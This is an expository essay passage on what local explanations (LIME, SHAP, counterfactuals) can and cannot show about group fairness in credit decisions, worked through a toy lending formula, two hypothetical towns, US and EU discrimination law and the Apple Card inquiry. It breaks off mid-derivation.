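# Local explanations and group fairness: what explaining individual decisions can show about bias, and what a group-level audit needs

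## Automated decisions, local explanations and claims of fairness

Statistical models now help decide who gets a loan, whom an employer interviews, which patients receive extra care and which defendants get bail. A local explanation is an account of why such a model gave a particular output for one case, such as why it turned down this applicant, not why it turns down applicants in general. A claim that a model is fair usually concerns how its decisions or mistakes are distributed across groups of people, such as women and men. Researchers have often offered explanations as evidence of fairness. How well an explanation supports a claim of fairness depends on what the explanation contains and which of several meanings "fair" has.

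### A lender, its decisions and its error rates

Consider a lender whose model uses two facts about each applicant, annual income in thousands and years of credit history. It combines them into a score:

score = 60 + 1 × (income − 40) + 2 × (history − 6)

The average applicant earns 40,000 a year and has six years of credit history, and the average score is 60. Every extra thousand in income adds one point, and every extra year of history adds two. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or above. Real credit models have many more inputs and usually a more complicated formula, but a reader can check every explanation of this one by hand.

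The decision is whether the lender approves the loan. The outcome is whether the borrower then repays or defaults, which is unknown for applicants the lender rejects. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on the basis of which the law forbids unequal treatment or an auditor checks for it. The formula contains no protected attributes.

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan and 70 of them would repay. The lender approves 63 of those 70 and 12 of the 30 who would default, so the approval rate is 75%. The base rate, the share of applicants who would repay, is 70%. The true positive rate, the share of would-be repayers the lender approves, is 90% (63 of 70). The false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters it approves, is 40% (12 of 30). "Positive" here means approval, which the applicant wants. In criminal justice it usually means "high risk", so a false positive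 there harms the person concerned.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use the same rates for credit scores and note that choosing a cutoff trades one kind of error against the other. If this lender raised its cutoff from 50 to 60, it would lend to fewer people who would default and fewer who would repay. An auditor who has each applicant's group and outcome can compute all four rates for women and men separately.

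### Explaining one rejection

One applicant earns 30,000 and has four years of credit history. The score is 60 − 10 − 4 = 46, four points below the cutoff, so the lender rejects the application.

In the European Union, an applicant in this position can have a legal right to know why. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer has a right to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

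Several methods can produce a local explanation. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) chose the most widely used method from each of three families: LIME, SHAP and a generator of counterfactual explanations. All three are "post-hoc", which means that an analyst applies them to a model after it has been trained. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. The table compares the rejected applicant with three altered versions, in which the average value replaces one or both of the applicant's real values.

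| Income (thousands) | Credit history (years) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (average) | 6 (average) | 60 | approve |
| 30 | 6 (average) | 50 | approve |
| 40 (average) | 4 | 56 | approve |
| 30 | 4 | 46 | reject |

**LIME** stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed the method for models too complicated to describe as a whole. They reasoned that a simple model may imitate the complicated one well enough near any single case. The procedure has five steps.

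1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text, and mark each part 1 for present.
2. Make many altered copies by switching randomly chosen parts to 0.
3. Run every copy through the original model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original case.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

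In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the closeness weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity, for instance a cap on the number of parts that g may use. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case. It adds up π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies, where z is a copy in the model's own format and z′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), with D the distance from the original case. A copy far away counts for almost nothing, and the analyst's choice of σ settles how far "far" is.

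For the loan, 1 stands for the applicant's own value and 0 for the average value. The altered copies are then the rows of the table. A simple model that starts at 60, subtracts 10 if the income is the applicant's own and subtracts 4 if the history is, reproduces all four scores exactly. The closeness weights make no difference here because the lender's formula is itself a weighted sum, but they matter a great deal on a curved model. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that an input can matter near one case and hardly at all across the model as a whole, or the reverse.

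They also give an example of how such explanations can be useful. A classifier trained to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism correctly sorted 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. One explanation was enough to reveal a problem that the accuracy figure did not show.

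**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. The players here are the inputs. Start with the average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant. Reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far each one moves the expected output. Then repeat for every possible order of revealing them and average the movements. For input i the result is

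φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

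Two inputs can be ordered in two ways. If income comes first, the expected score drops from 60 to 50, and history then takes it to 46. If history comes first, the score drops from 60 to 56, and income then takes it to 46. Either way, income accounts for −10 and history for −4. This assumes that income and history are independent. Under the same assumption, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for any weighted-sum model, which is to multiply each input's weight by its difference from the average. This gives 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 for income and 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 for history.

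The average and the contributions add up to the applicant's score (60 − 10 − 4 = 46). Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". They prove that only the Shapley value satisfies it along with two other requirements: an input missing from the case gets zero, and an input's number must not fall when the model changes to rely on it at least as much in every combination. LIME with its usual weights can violate local accuracy or the last requirement, although a special choice of weights turns LIME into a way of computing SHAP. Shapley values are hard to compute because the number of sets doubles with each input, and 30 inputs make more than a billion sets. Most software therefore estimates the values from samples or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

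The orderings matter when the output is not a plain sum. For example, the output could be the decision itself, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, with the average applicant still standing in for anything unknown. If income comes first, the decision stays at 1, because a score of 50 just passes, and history then changes it to 0. If history comes first, the decision also stays at 1, and income then changes it to 0. Each input accounts for the whole change in one ordering and none of it in the other, so each gets −0.5. This explanation makes income and history look equally at fault, while the explanation of the score attributes two and a half times as much to income as to history. Both explanations give correct Shapley values, but for different outputs. From here on, the explained output is the score, with −10 for income and −4 for history.

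**Counterfactual explanations.** An applicant may care less about how a score was calculated than about what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) doubted that people without training could use local approximations such as LIME's, because it is hard to convey the range over which they hold. They proposed telling people which facts of their own case would have had to be different to change the decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a person with an income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They argue that such a statement can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without requiring the lender to disclose its formula.

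The method searches for the altered case x′ that lies closest to the real case x and produces the desired output y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes a result that misses the target, and the second penalizes distance from the real case. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input typically varies among people, and adding up the results.

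The rejected applicant needs four more points to reach 50. Raising income to 34,000 or history to six years, with the other input unchanged, would be exactly enough. Which change is smaller depends on how much each input typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 8,000 and histories by two years, the income change has size 4/8 = 0.5 and the history change 2/2 = 1, so the explanation is that 4,000 more in income would have brought approval. If incomes vary by 5,000 and histories by three years, the sizes are 0.8 and about 0.67, so the closest change is two more years of history. An income of 32,000 with five years of history also reaches 50, but the size of this combined change always lies between the other two. The distance measure therefore favours changes to a single input, which are easier to explain. The running example uses the change of 4,000 more in income.

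A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. When they measured distance without scaling the inputs, the counterfactuals changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Scaling the inputs kept the values in a sensible range. Even a sensible counterfactual may involve something the person cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several. The explicit aims of DiCE, the counterfactual method in the study by Papanikou and colleagues, include realistic changes and a variety of alternatives.

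The law-school network also shows when a counterfactual can reveal discrimination. For the Black students in the example, the changes that produced an average predicted grade included changing their race to white. The search never changed a white student's race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that when a counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

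Unlike the law-school network, the lender's model has no input for group membership. SHAP and LIME divide the score between income and history, so they attribute nothing to the applicant's sex or race, and no counterfactual can change either. A woman and a man who each have an income of 30,000 and four years of history would both score 46 and receive the same explanation. That explanation is a correct and complete account of how the formula produced the score. Explanations of complicated models are less reliable, since attributions can change with the method or even from one run to the next. Large language models can also write out reasons for their own decisions, but this is different from an analyst measuring how a model responds to its inputs.

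### Fair process, fair treatment of individuals, fair results for groups

Someone who reads the explanation and calls the lender fair may mean that it used acceptable information. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues measure this kind of fairness, which they call process fairness, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They define a model's process fairness as the share of survey respondents who consider all of its inputs fair to use, so adding an input can never raise it. For each of two criminal-justice prediction tasks, they asked 200 US workers on an online job platform whether each input was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to be falsely predicted to be high risk.

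Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected such judgments to reflect whether a person chose the characteristic, how reliably it can be measured, whether using it invades privacy and whether it causally affects the outcome. Income and credit history would probably do well on most of these counts, but not all. For example, a 22-year-old cannot choose to have twenty years of credit history.

The simplest process claim is that the model does not use the protected attribute. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and the lender satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues regard it as ineffective because other inputs can be proxies, which carry the same information without naming the attribute.

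Others think that process involves more than a list of inputs. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) calls the input-based view "narrow and misguided" as a reading of procedural justice in law. Procedural justice concerns the institutions around a decision, including whether people can contest it and whether anyone exercised due diligence. On that view, the lender's process also includes how it handles complaints, which no attribution method covers.

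Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, have a different objection. They ask whether a model applies the same logic to different people, and argue that it can do so even with race among its inputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two hypothetical loan applicants who are alike in everything except their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. A check of approvals alone would miss the difference. The lender in the running example passes the same-logic test as well as the simpler one, since it applies one formula to everybody.

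A second meaning of "fair" concerns pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that any two people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Their condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probabilities of approval and rejection for person x, D measures how far two people's probabilities differ, and d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. The larger the real difference between two applicants, the more differently the lender may treat them.

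Whether a lender has treated two applicants fairly depends largely on d, the measure of how similar they are. Suppose both earn 35,000. One has eight years of credit history in the country, scores 59 and gets the loan. The other moved there two years ago after repaying loans abroad for six years, scores 47 and is refused. They are quite different if d compares only the lender's two inputs, but may be nearly the same if it compares how likely they are to repay, in which case the lender has treated one of them unfairly. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to argument, perhaps with a regulator setting it. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

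Under a strict cutoff, nearly identical applicants can get different decisions. An applicant with four years of history gets the loan at an income of 34,000 but not at 33,900. Dwork and colleagues therefore use randomized decisions, so that the probability of approval can rise gradually with income.

Group fairness compares rates between groups. An auditor might ask whether the lender approves women and men at the same rate, or whether women who would repay are as likely to get a loan as men who would repay. Hardt and colleagues call the second comparison "equal opportunity", one of several formal measures of group fairness. Claims about group fairness describe a whole population of decisions, so no single applicant's file can make them true or false.

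Fair treatment of individuals and equal approval rates across groups do not guarantee each other. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition ensures similar approval rates in two groups only if the groups are similar, meaning that one could be made to match the other with little shifting of people along the scale d. Hardt and colleagues observe that a lender could have equal rates while approving the well-qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other.

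The choice between these meanings can have legal consequences. The US rules on credit discrimination long included an "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its results for a group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, published a rule that removes the test, effective July 21. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

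Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports the bureau's argument that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects. Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, told the outlet that the rule invites big banks and technology firms to discriminate. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that many mortgage lenders still face claims about group effects under the Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws allow such claims for other kinds of credit. A US lender's exposure to such a claim over an unsecured personal loan may now depend on the state.

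### From explanations to claims about groups

To explain the score of 46, an analyst needs the lender's formula, the applicant's income and history, and the averages, but no data on outcomes or groups. The measures that Hardt and colleagues propose use the decision or score, the outcome and the protected attribute of each person, but not the inputs or the formula. Hardt and colleagues left these out deliberately, in part because the formula behind a score is often secret. The explanation and the group measures have only the score and the decision in common.

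Many researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions about group fairness from local explanations. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their statements about explanations and fairness into seven typical claims. One is that explanations allow people to report on a model's fairness in the formal, mathematical sense. Some of the articles present a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal approval rates. Deck and colleagues found many of the claims vague about which kind of fairness was involved and how an explanation would produce it.

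Experimental evidence is mixed on whether a decision process that people find acceptable also produces acceptable results across groups. On the two criminal-justice datasets, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that models using inputs people considered fair also tended to have smaller disparities in outcomes, though they were somewhat less accurate. Wachter and colleagues cite an earlier paper, Grgić-Hlača et al. (2016), for the opposite result, that relying mainly on inputs people believed to be fair slightly increased the racial bias of the predictions. These conflicting results suggest that the link depends on the data, which an explanation of one decision does not include. Wachter and colleagues thought it unclear whether explaining individual decisions could help enforce fairness at all, and expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias.

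The lender can explain every rejection it has made as exactly as it explained the 46. If all those explanations are true and none mentions sex or race, can we conclude anything about how its approvals and errors are distributed between women and men, or among racial groups?

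## Why explaining each decision does not show fairness between groups

To get from the lender's explanations to a conclusion about groups, someone could argue from three premises.

1. Each explanation is an accurate account of what drove its decision.
2. No explanation cites a protected attribute.
3. A model whose every decision rests on acceptable factors treats groups fairly.

These premises would imply that the lender's model treats groups fairly. The first two are true of this lender, whose formula uses only income and credit history. Explanations of more complicated models are often inaccurate, but even if they were perfect, the argument would still depend on the third premise. That premise is false for group fairness. It sounds plausible because it is hard to see how decisions could add up to something objectionable if nothing objectionable went into any of them, but a small example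 is enough to prove it false.

### Two towns with the same explanations

Suppose the lender operates in two towns. Each has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, which could be men and women or two racial groups. Every applicant has one of two profiles. Some earn 45,000 and have seven years of credit history, so they score 67 and get the loan. The others earn 30,000 and have four years of credit history, so they score 46 and do not get it.

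The averages that SHAP uses for comparison are 40,000 and six years in both towns. Every successful applicant therefore gets the same explanation, +5 for income and +2 for history. Every rejected applicant gets −10 for income and −4 for history, and the counterfactual that 4,000 more in income would have been enough. The towns differ only in who has which profile.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio of approval rates (B to A) |
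|---|---|---|---|
| Town one | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Town two | 800 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.5 |

An applicant who moved from one town to the other would keep the same score, decision and explanation. The first two premises hold in both towns, and income and credit history are equally acceptable in both. If the third premise were true, the lender would treat the groups fairly in both towns. But in town two, members of group B get loans at half the rate of group A, so the third premise is false if fairness is measured by approval rates.

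Collecting more explanations does not help. Both towns contain the same 2,000 pairs of income and history, and each produces 1,200 approvals and 800 rejections. An auditor who had all 2,000 explanations from each town, but did not know who belonged to which group, would therefore have two identical sets. Replacing the fixed averages with each town's own would not help either, because average income is 39,000 and average history is 5.8 years in both.

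The same reasoning applies to a model with any number of inputs. The approval rate of a group g is

approval rate(g) = Σ a(x) × p(x | g)

where the sum runs over all possible profiles x, a(x) is 1 if the lender approves that profile and 0 if it does not, and p(x | g) is the share of group g that has it. An explanation of a decision about x depends on the model, on x and on the reference data. It does not depend on p(x | g). That share can change, and the approval rate with it, while every explanation stays the same.

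### Equal approval rates with unequal errors

In town one, the lender approves both groups at the same rate, but it may still make different mistakes in each. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would repay a loan, and that they divide as follows.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, rejected | Would default, approved | Would default, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 | 150 | 350 |
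| Group B | 350 | 150 | 250 | 250 |

The lender still approves 600 people in each group, and the base rate is 50% in both. But the true positive rate is 90% in group A (450 of 500) and 70% in group B (350 of 500), so someone who would repay is three times as likely to be rejected in group B as in group A. The false positive rates also differ, at 30% in group A and 50% in group B. The lender therefore fails the "equal opportunity" test that Hardt and colleagues proposed, even though it passes a test of equal approval rates.

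This happens because the same profile predicts different repayment rates in the two groups. Of the people who earn 30,000 and have four years of credit history, 12.5% in group A would repay (50 of 400), compared with 37.5% in group B (150 of 400). Perhaps many in group B have repaid loans abroad or from relatives, which a credit record leaves out. Deck and colleagues use the term "differential subgroup validity" for an input that predicts an outcome differently in different groups. In one of their examples, only some students can afford coaching and a second attempt at an admission test, so the same score may not predict the same success at college.

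Explaining a score cannot reveal any of this, because a score of 46 breaks down into 60 − 10 − 4 whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

### Proxies and base rates

Town two shows why computer scientists distrust "fairness through unawareness". The lender ignores group membership, but income and credit history are proxies for it there. Someone who saw only the applicants' profiles could correctly guess the group of 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants by assigning those with the higher income to group A and those with the lower income to group B. In town one, the same method would be right half the time. The formula is the same in both towns, but whether an input is a proxy depends on the population, so an auditor cannot find out by studying the formula alone.

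Deck and colleagues call this overlap between inputs and group membership "redundant encoding". They point out that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between a protected attribute and other inputs. SHAP gives income a value of −10 in both towns, even though low incomes are equally common in both groups in town one and three times as common in group B as in group A in town two.

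The groups may also have different base rates of repayment. Suppose that in town two, 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, but the ratio of approval rates is still 0.5. A gap in approvals can therefore come from a lender that predicts repayment perfectly or from one that refuses reliable people in group B. We can distinguish these cases only with data on repayment, since the explanations would be the same in both.

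Deck and colleagues conclude that low importance for the protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for group fairness, because other features can encode the attribute and base rates can differ between groups. Town two shows that low importance is not sufficient, since the attribute contributes nothing to any score there, yet one group's approval rate is half the other's.

Approval rates can be equal even when the protected attribute has a large effect on the scores. Suppose the applicants in town two are more varied. As before, 80% of group A and 40% of group B score 50 or more, but another 40% of group B score between 42 and 49. If the lender adds eight points to the score of everyone in group B, 80% of each group will pass. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for weighted sums then gives group membership a value of +4 for each member of B and −4 for each member of A. The approval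 rates are equal because the scores depend on group membership. US law generally forbids lenders to adjust scores by sex or race in this way, and the example is meant only to show what an auditor can learn from an attribution.

A recent experiment showed a similar mismatch in real data. In *FairLint-DL* (2026), Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari present a code editor tool that checks datasets for bias. It trains a small neural network on the data, then calculates SHAP values and group comparisons for that network. They tested it on the Adult dataset, 32,561 records from a 1994 US census database, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

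When the tool compared racial groups, the ratio of their rates of favourable predictions was 0.564. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Yet race, which was one of the network's inputs, had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, against 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. An analyst who saw only these scores might have concluded that race hardly mattered.

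Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influenced the predictions through correlated inputs. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the suspected inputs. The exact ratio also needs some caution because it comes from 500 test cases and the tool splits every attribute into two groups. They acknowledge that this split is unsuitable for attributes with more than two categories, and race has five in this dataset. The network is also the tool's own stand-in, so its results may not carry over to a model in actual use.

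They report the opposite mismatch for German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. The tool flagged all 200 applicants it tested as victims of individual discrimination by age or sex, yet the overall ratio was 0.94, well above 0.8. This result is less convincing because the tool can score uncertainty as discrimination. It alters a person's protected attributes, averages the network's predictions over the altered versions and calculates how uncertain that average is. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance, whatever their age or sex, would get the worst possible score without discriminating. The network was right about only 68.5% of German Credit cases, so ordinary uncertainty could account for much of the finding.

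### Attempts to save the argument

A defender of the lender could reply that fairness concerns only the process. If a fair process just means one that uses acceptable inputs, the third premise becomes true by definition. This position is coherent, but it reduces the conclusion to the claim that the lender used acceptable inputs. That doesn't show whether women who would repay are as likely to get a loan as men who would, which is what someone asking about group fairness wants to know.

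The process view also makes an assumption about why groups differ. Deck and colleagues, citing Binns (2020), note that fairness through unawareness assumes these differences reflect personal choices, not injustice. In town two, group B may have lower incomes because employers have refused to hire its members for better-paid jobs. A lender that ignores group membership would then pass that disadvantage on. One can still think that lenders are not responsible for repairing it, but that is a moral judgement that an explanation of a score cannot provide.

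A fair process also requires more than acceptable inputs. Deck and colleagues cite Leventhal's (1980) list of six components: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, bias suppression and correctability. They mention that explanations can sometimes help with bias suppression.

An auditor can compare approval rates using only the decisions and each applicant's group. A complete set of explanations comes with the decisions, but the auditor still needs the group labels. With those, anyone can count 800 approvals in group A and 400 in group B in town two without using the explanations. Averaging attributions within each group can then help trace the gap to particular inputs. To compare true positive rates, the auditor also needs outcomes, which neither the decisions nor the explanations contain.

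The third premise would still be false if it counted an input as acceptable only when the input is not a proxy. In town one, both groups have the same profiles in the same proportions, so income and history carry no information about group membership, yet the true positive rates can still be 90% and 70%. The stricter premise would also make income acceptable in town one but not in town two, so the lender would need data on groups to show that its explanations cite only acceptable factors. The explanations would then depend on a group-level test and could not replace it.

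### What one explanation can reveal

Auditors can use explanations to find a problem more easily than to rule one out. A single accurate explanation that listed "sex: −6" would show that the model used sex, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that it never does. The law-school counterfactuals that changed Black students' race showed in the same way that the model used race.

Explanations that show no direct use of sex do not establish that a model is fair between groups. Ten thousand of them might persuade an auditor that the model does not use sex directly, though for the lender, reading the formula would be enough to establish that. The auditor still would not know each group's approval rate, since decisions in town two can yield such explanations indefinitely. Deck and colleagues warn against treating explanations as a "fairness proof" for this kind of reason.

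An explanation can show that a model relied on a protected attribute, which may be unlawful in itself, but it does not show that one group fares worse overall. For example, if a lender added eight points to the scores of applicants in group B and approved both groups at the same rate, thousands of explanations would still show that the model relied on group membership.

In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) trained several models on data about COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One was a logistic regression, a simple model whose weights anyone can read. Its weights suggested that being under 25 and being African American contributed most to a "high risk" label. Few readers would miss those effects, but Alikhademi and colleagues warn that someone reading the same weights could easily overlook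 proxies or imbalances in the data.

They also checked four explanation tools, including LIME, for features useful in finding bias. All four could identify influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of attributes that the user had marked as sensitive. The comparison recorded only whether each feature existed, not how well it worked. It dates from 2021, so it is a poor guide to current software. Newer tools such as FairLint-DL calculate group comparisons alongside the attributions, but these comparisons still require group labels, which the explanation methods do not need.

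### Reasons for refusal and proof of discrimination

The law has separate rules for explaining a decision to one person and for proving discrimination against a group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives people a right to know why a lender turned them down. Lenders usually comply by giving a short list of reasons, generally no more than four, according to *Towards algorithm auditing*. For the applicant with a score of 46, "income too low" and "credit history too short" would cover everything in the formula. The duty applies to refusals, so a lender does not have to explain the size or terms of the credit it grants, as the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) points out.

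The same report distinguishes two forms of unlawful discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic, such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group.

Until this year, the federal regulation under the 1974 act recognised both. Under its "effects test", lenders could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that they could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. In town two, the ratio of 0.5 would have been enough to start such a dispute but not to settle it. The lender could have answered that income and history predict repayment, and the dispute would then have been about whether another formula could predict it as well with a smaller gap. A list of reasons for refusal contains no evidence on the size of the gap, the accuracy of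 the formula or the alternatives to it.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether explanations of a model already in use could meet the legal definitions. In a summary with the same title, El-Sharif (2022) explains that indirect discrimination requires a protected group to have been treated less favourably than a comparison group, through a criterion that seems neutral but indirectly involves a prohibited ground. A local explanation can help identify that criterion, but because it describes only one person, it cannot show whether one group was treated less favourably than the other.

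Vale and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are useful in many cases but cannot be the sole means of guaranteeing fair outcomes. They argue that the methods can be unstable and only approximate the model. They also argue that the methods are not designed to compare outcomes between groups, which would remain a problem even if every explanation were exact.

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists discrimination testing, as well as notices of refusal, among the purposes that summaries of a model can serve. This is compatible with the view that explaining each decision does not show fairness between groups, if the test for discrimination starts with outcomes and the explanations help to find the cause.

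The CFPB's April rule removed the effects test but left the duty to give reasons for a refusal unchanged. The new official commentary still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change. Under the federal credit rules, a lender like the one in town two must therefore still explain each rejection, but its unequal approval rates alone no longer count against it.

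The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to have it struck down, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports the second suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360 also covered the filing in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the rule stands, NCLC notes, anyone bringing a disparate-impact claim under the 1974 act will have to persuade a court that the bureau has misread the statute.

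Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal anti-discrimination law, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). In January the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages would survive that repeal because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. Consumer Finance Monitor therefore expects the change in credit rules to matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business lending.

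Several states have taken the opposite approach. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The eight extra points for group B are an extreme example of such a choice. A lender could also try to narrow a gap without using race, by looking for inputs that better predict repayment in the group it now misjudges.

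### The Apple Card inquiry

New York's financial regulator had to deal with both kinds of evidence after a public row about the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders said he and his wife had had a similar experience. Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

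The New York State Department of Financial Services asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. The bank was able to explain each of these decisions, citing factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. The explanations cited no protected attribute or unlawful factor, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy.

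The department did not rely on explanations of individual decisions to judge the effect on women as a group. Its statistical unit analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, which can compare women and men while holding other facts about them constant. The department found no violation of fair lending law and reported that women and men "with equivalent credit characteristics" had similar results.

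That is much better evidence than the individual explanations, because it covers everyone who applied in the period and could have revealed a pattern that no single file contained. But it compares applicants with equivalent credit characteristics. A regression that holds income and credit history constant would show no difference between the groups in town two, where people with the same income and history always get the same decision. It can detect a lender that treats equally qualified women and men differently, but not whether the measure of being qualified puts women at a disadvantage.

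Many of the complaints came from people who shared their finances with a spouse and expected the same terms, but the department found that the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one partner's name was on the mortgage, so only that partner had built a record of paying it. If that partner is more often the husband, credit history is partly a proxy for sex, even when a couple pays every bill together. The department also wrote that women and minorities still generally qualify for less credit, at a higher cost, than white men, and it called for changes to credit scoring and lending discrimination laws.

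## What can be learned by combining explanations within groups

Local explanations are better suited to finding the source of a gap between groups than to showing whether the gap exists. Averaging them within each group can show how much each input contributes to the gap, which approval rates alone cannot show.

### Splitting a score gap among the inputs

Suppose the lender has equally many applicants from groups A and B. Group A has an average income of 45,000 and an average credit history of seven years, and group B has averages of 35,000 and five years. The averages across all applicants are still 40,000 and six years, so an applicant's SHAP value is 1 × (income − 40) for income, measured in thousands, and 2 × (history − 6) for credit history, measured in years.

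| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SHAP value for income | +5 | −5 | 10 |
| Mean SHAP value for history | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Mean score | 67 | 53 | 14 |

Income accounts for 10 of the 14 points and history for the other four. SHAP values split the gap in mean scores exactly like this for any model, because local accuracy makes every applicant's score a sum:

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ(x)

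Here φ₀ is the average output and φᵢ(x) is the SHAP value of input i. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

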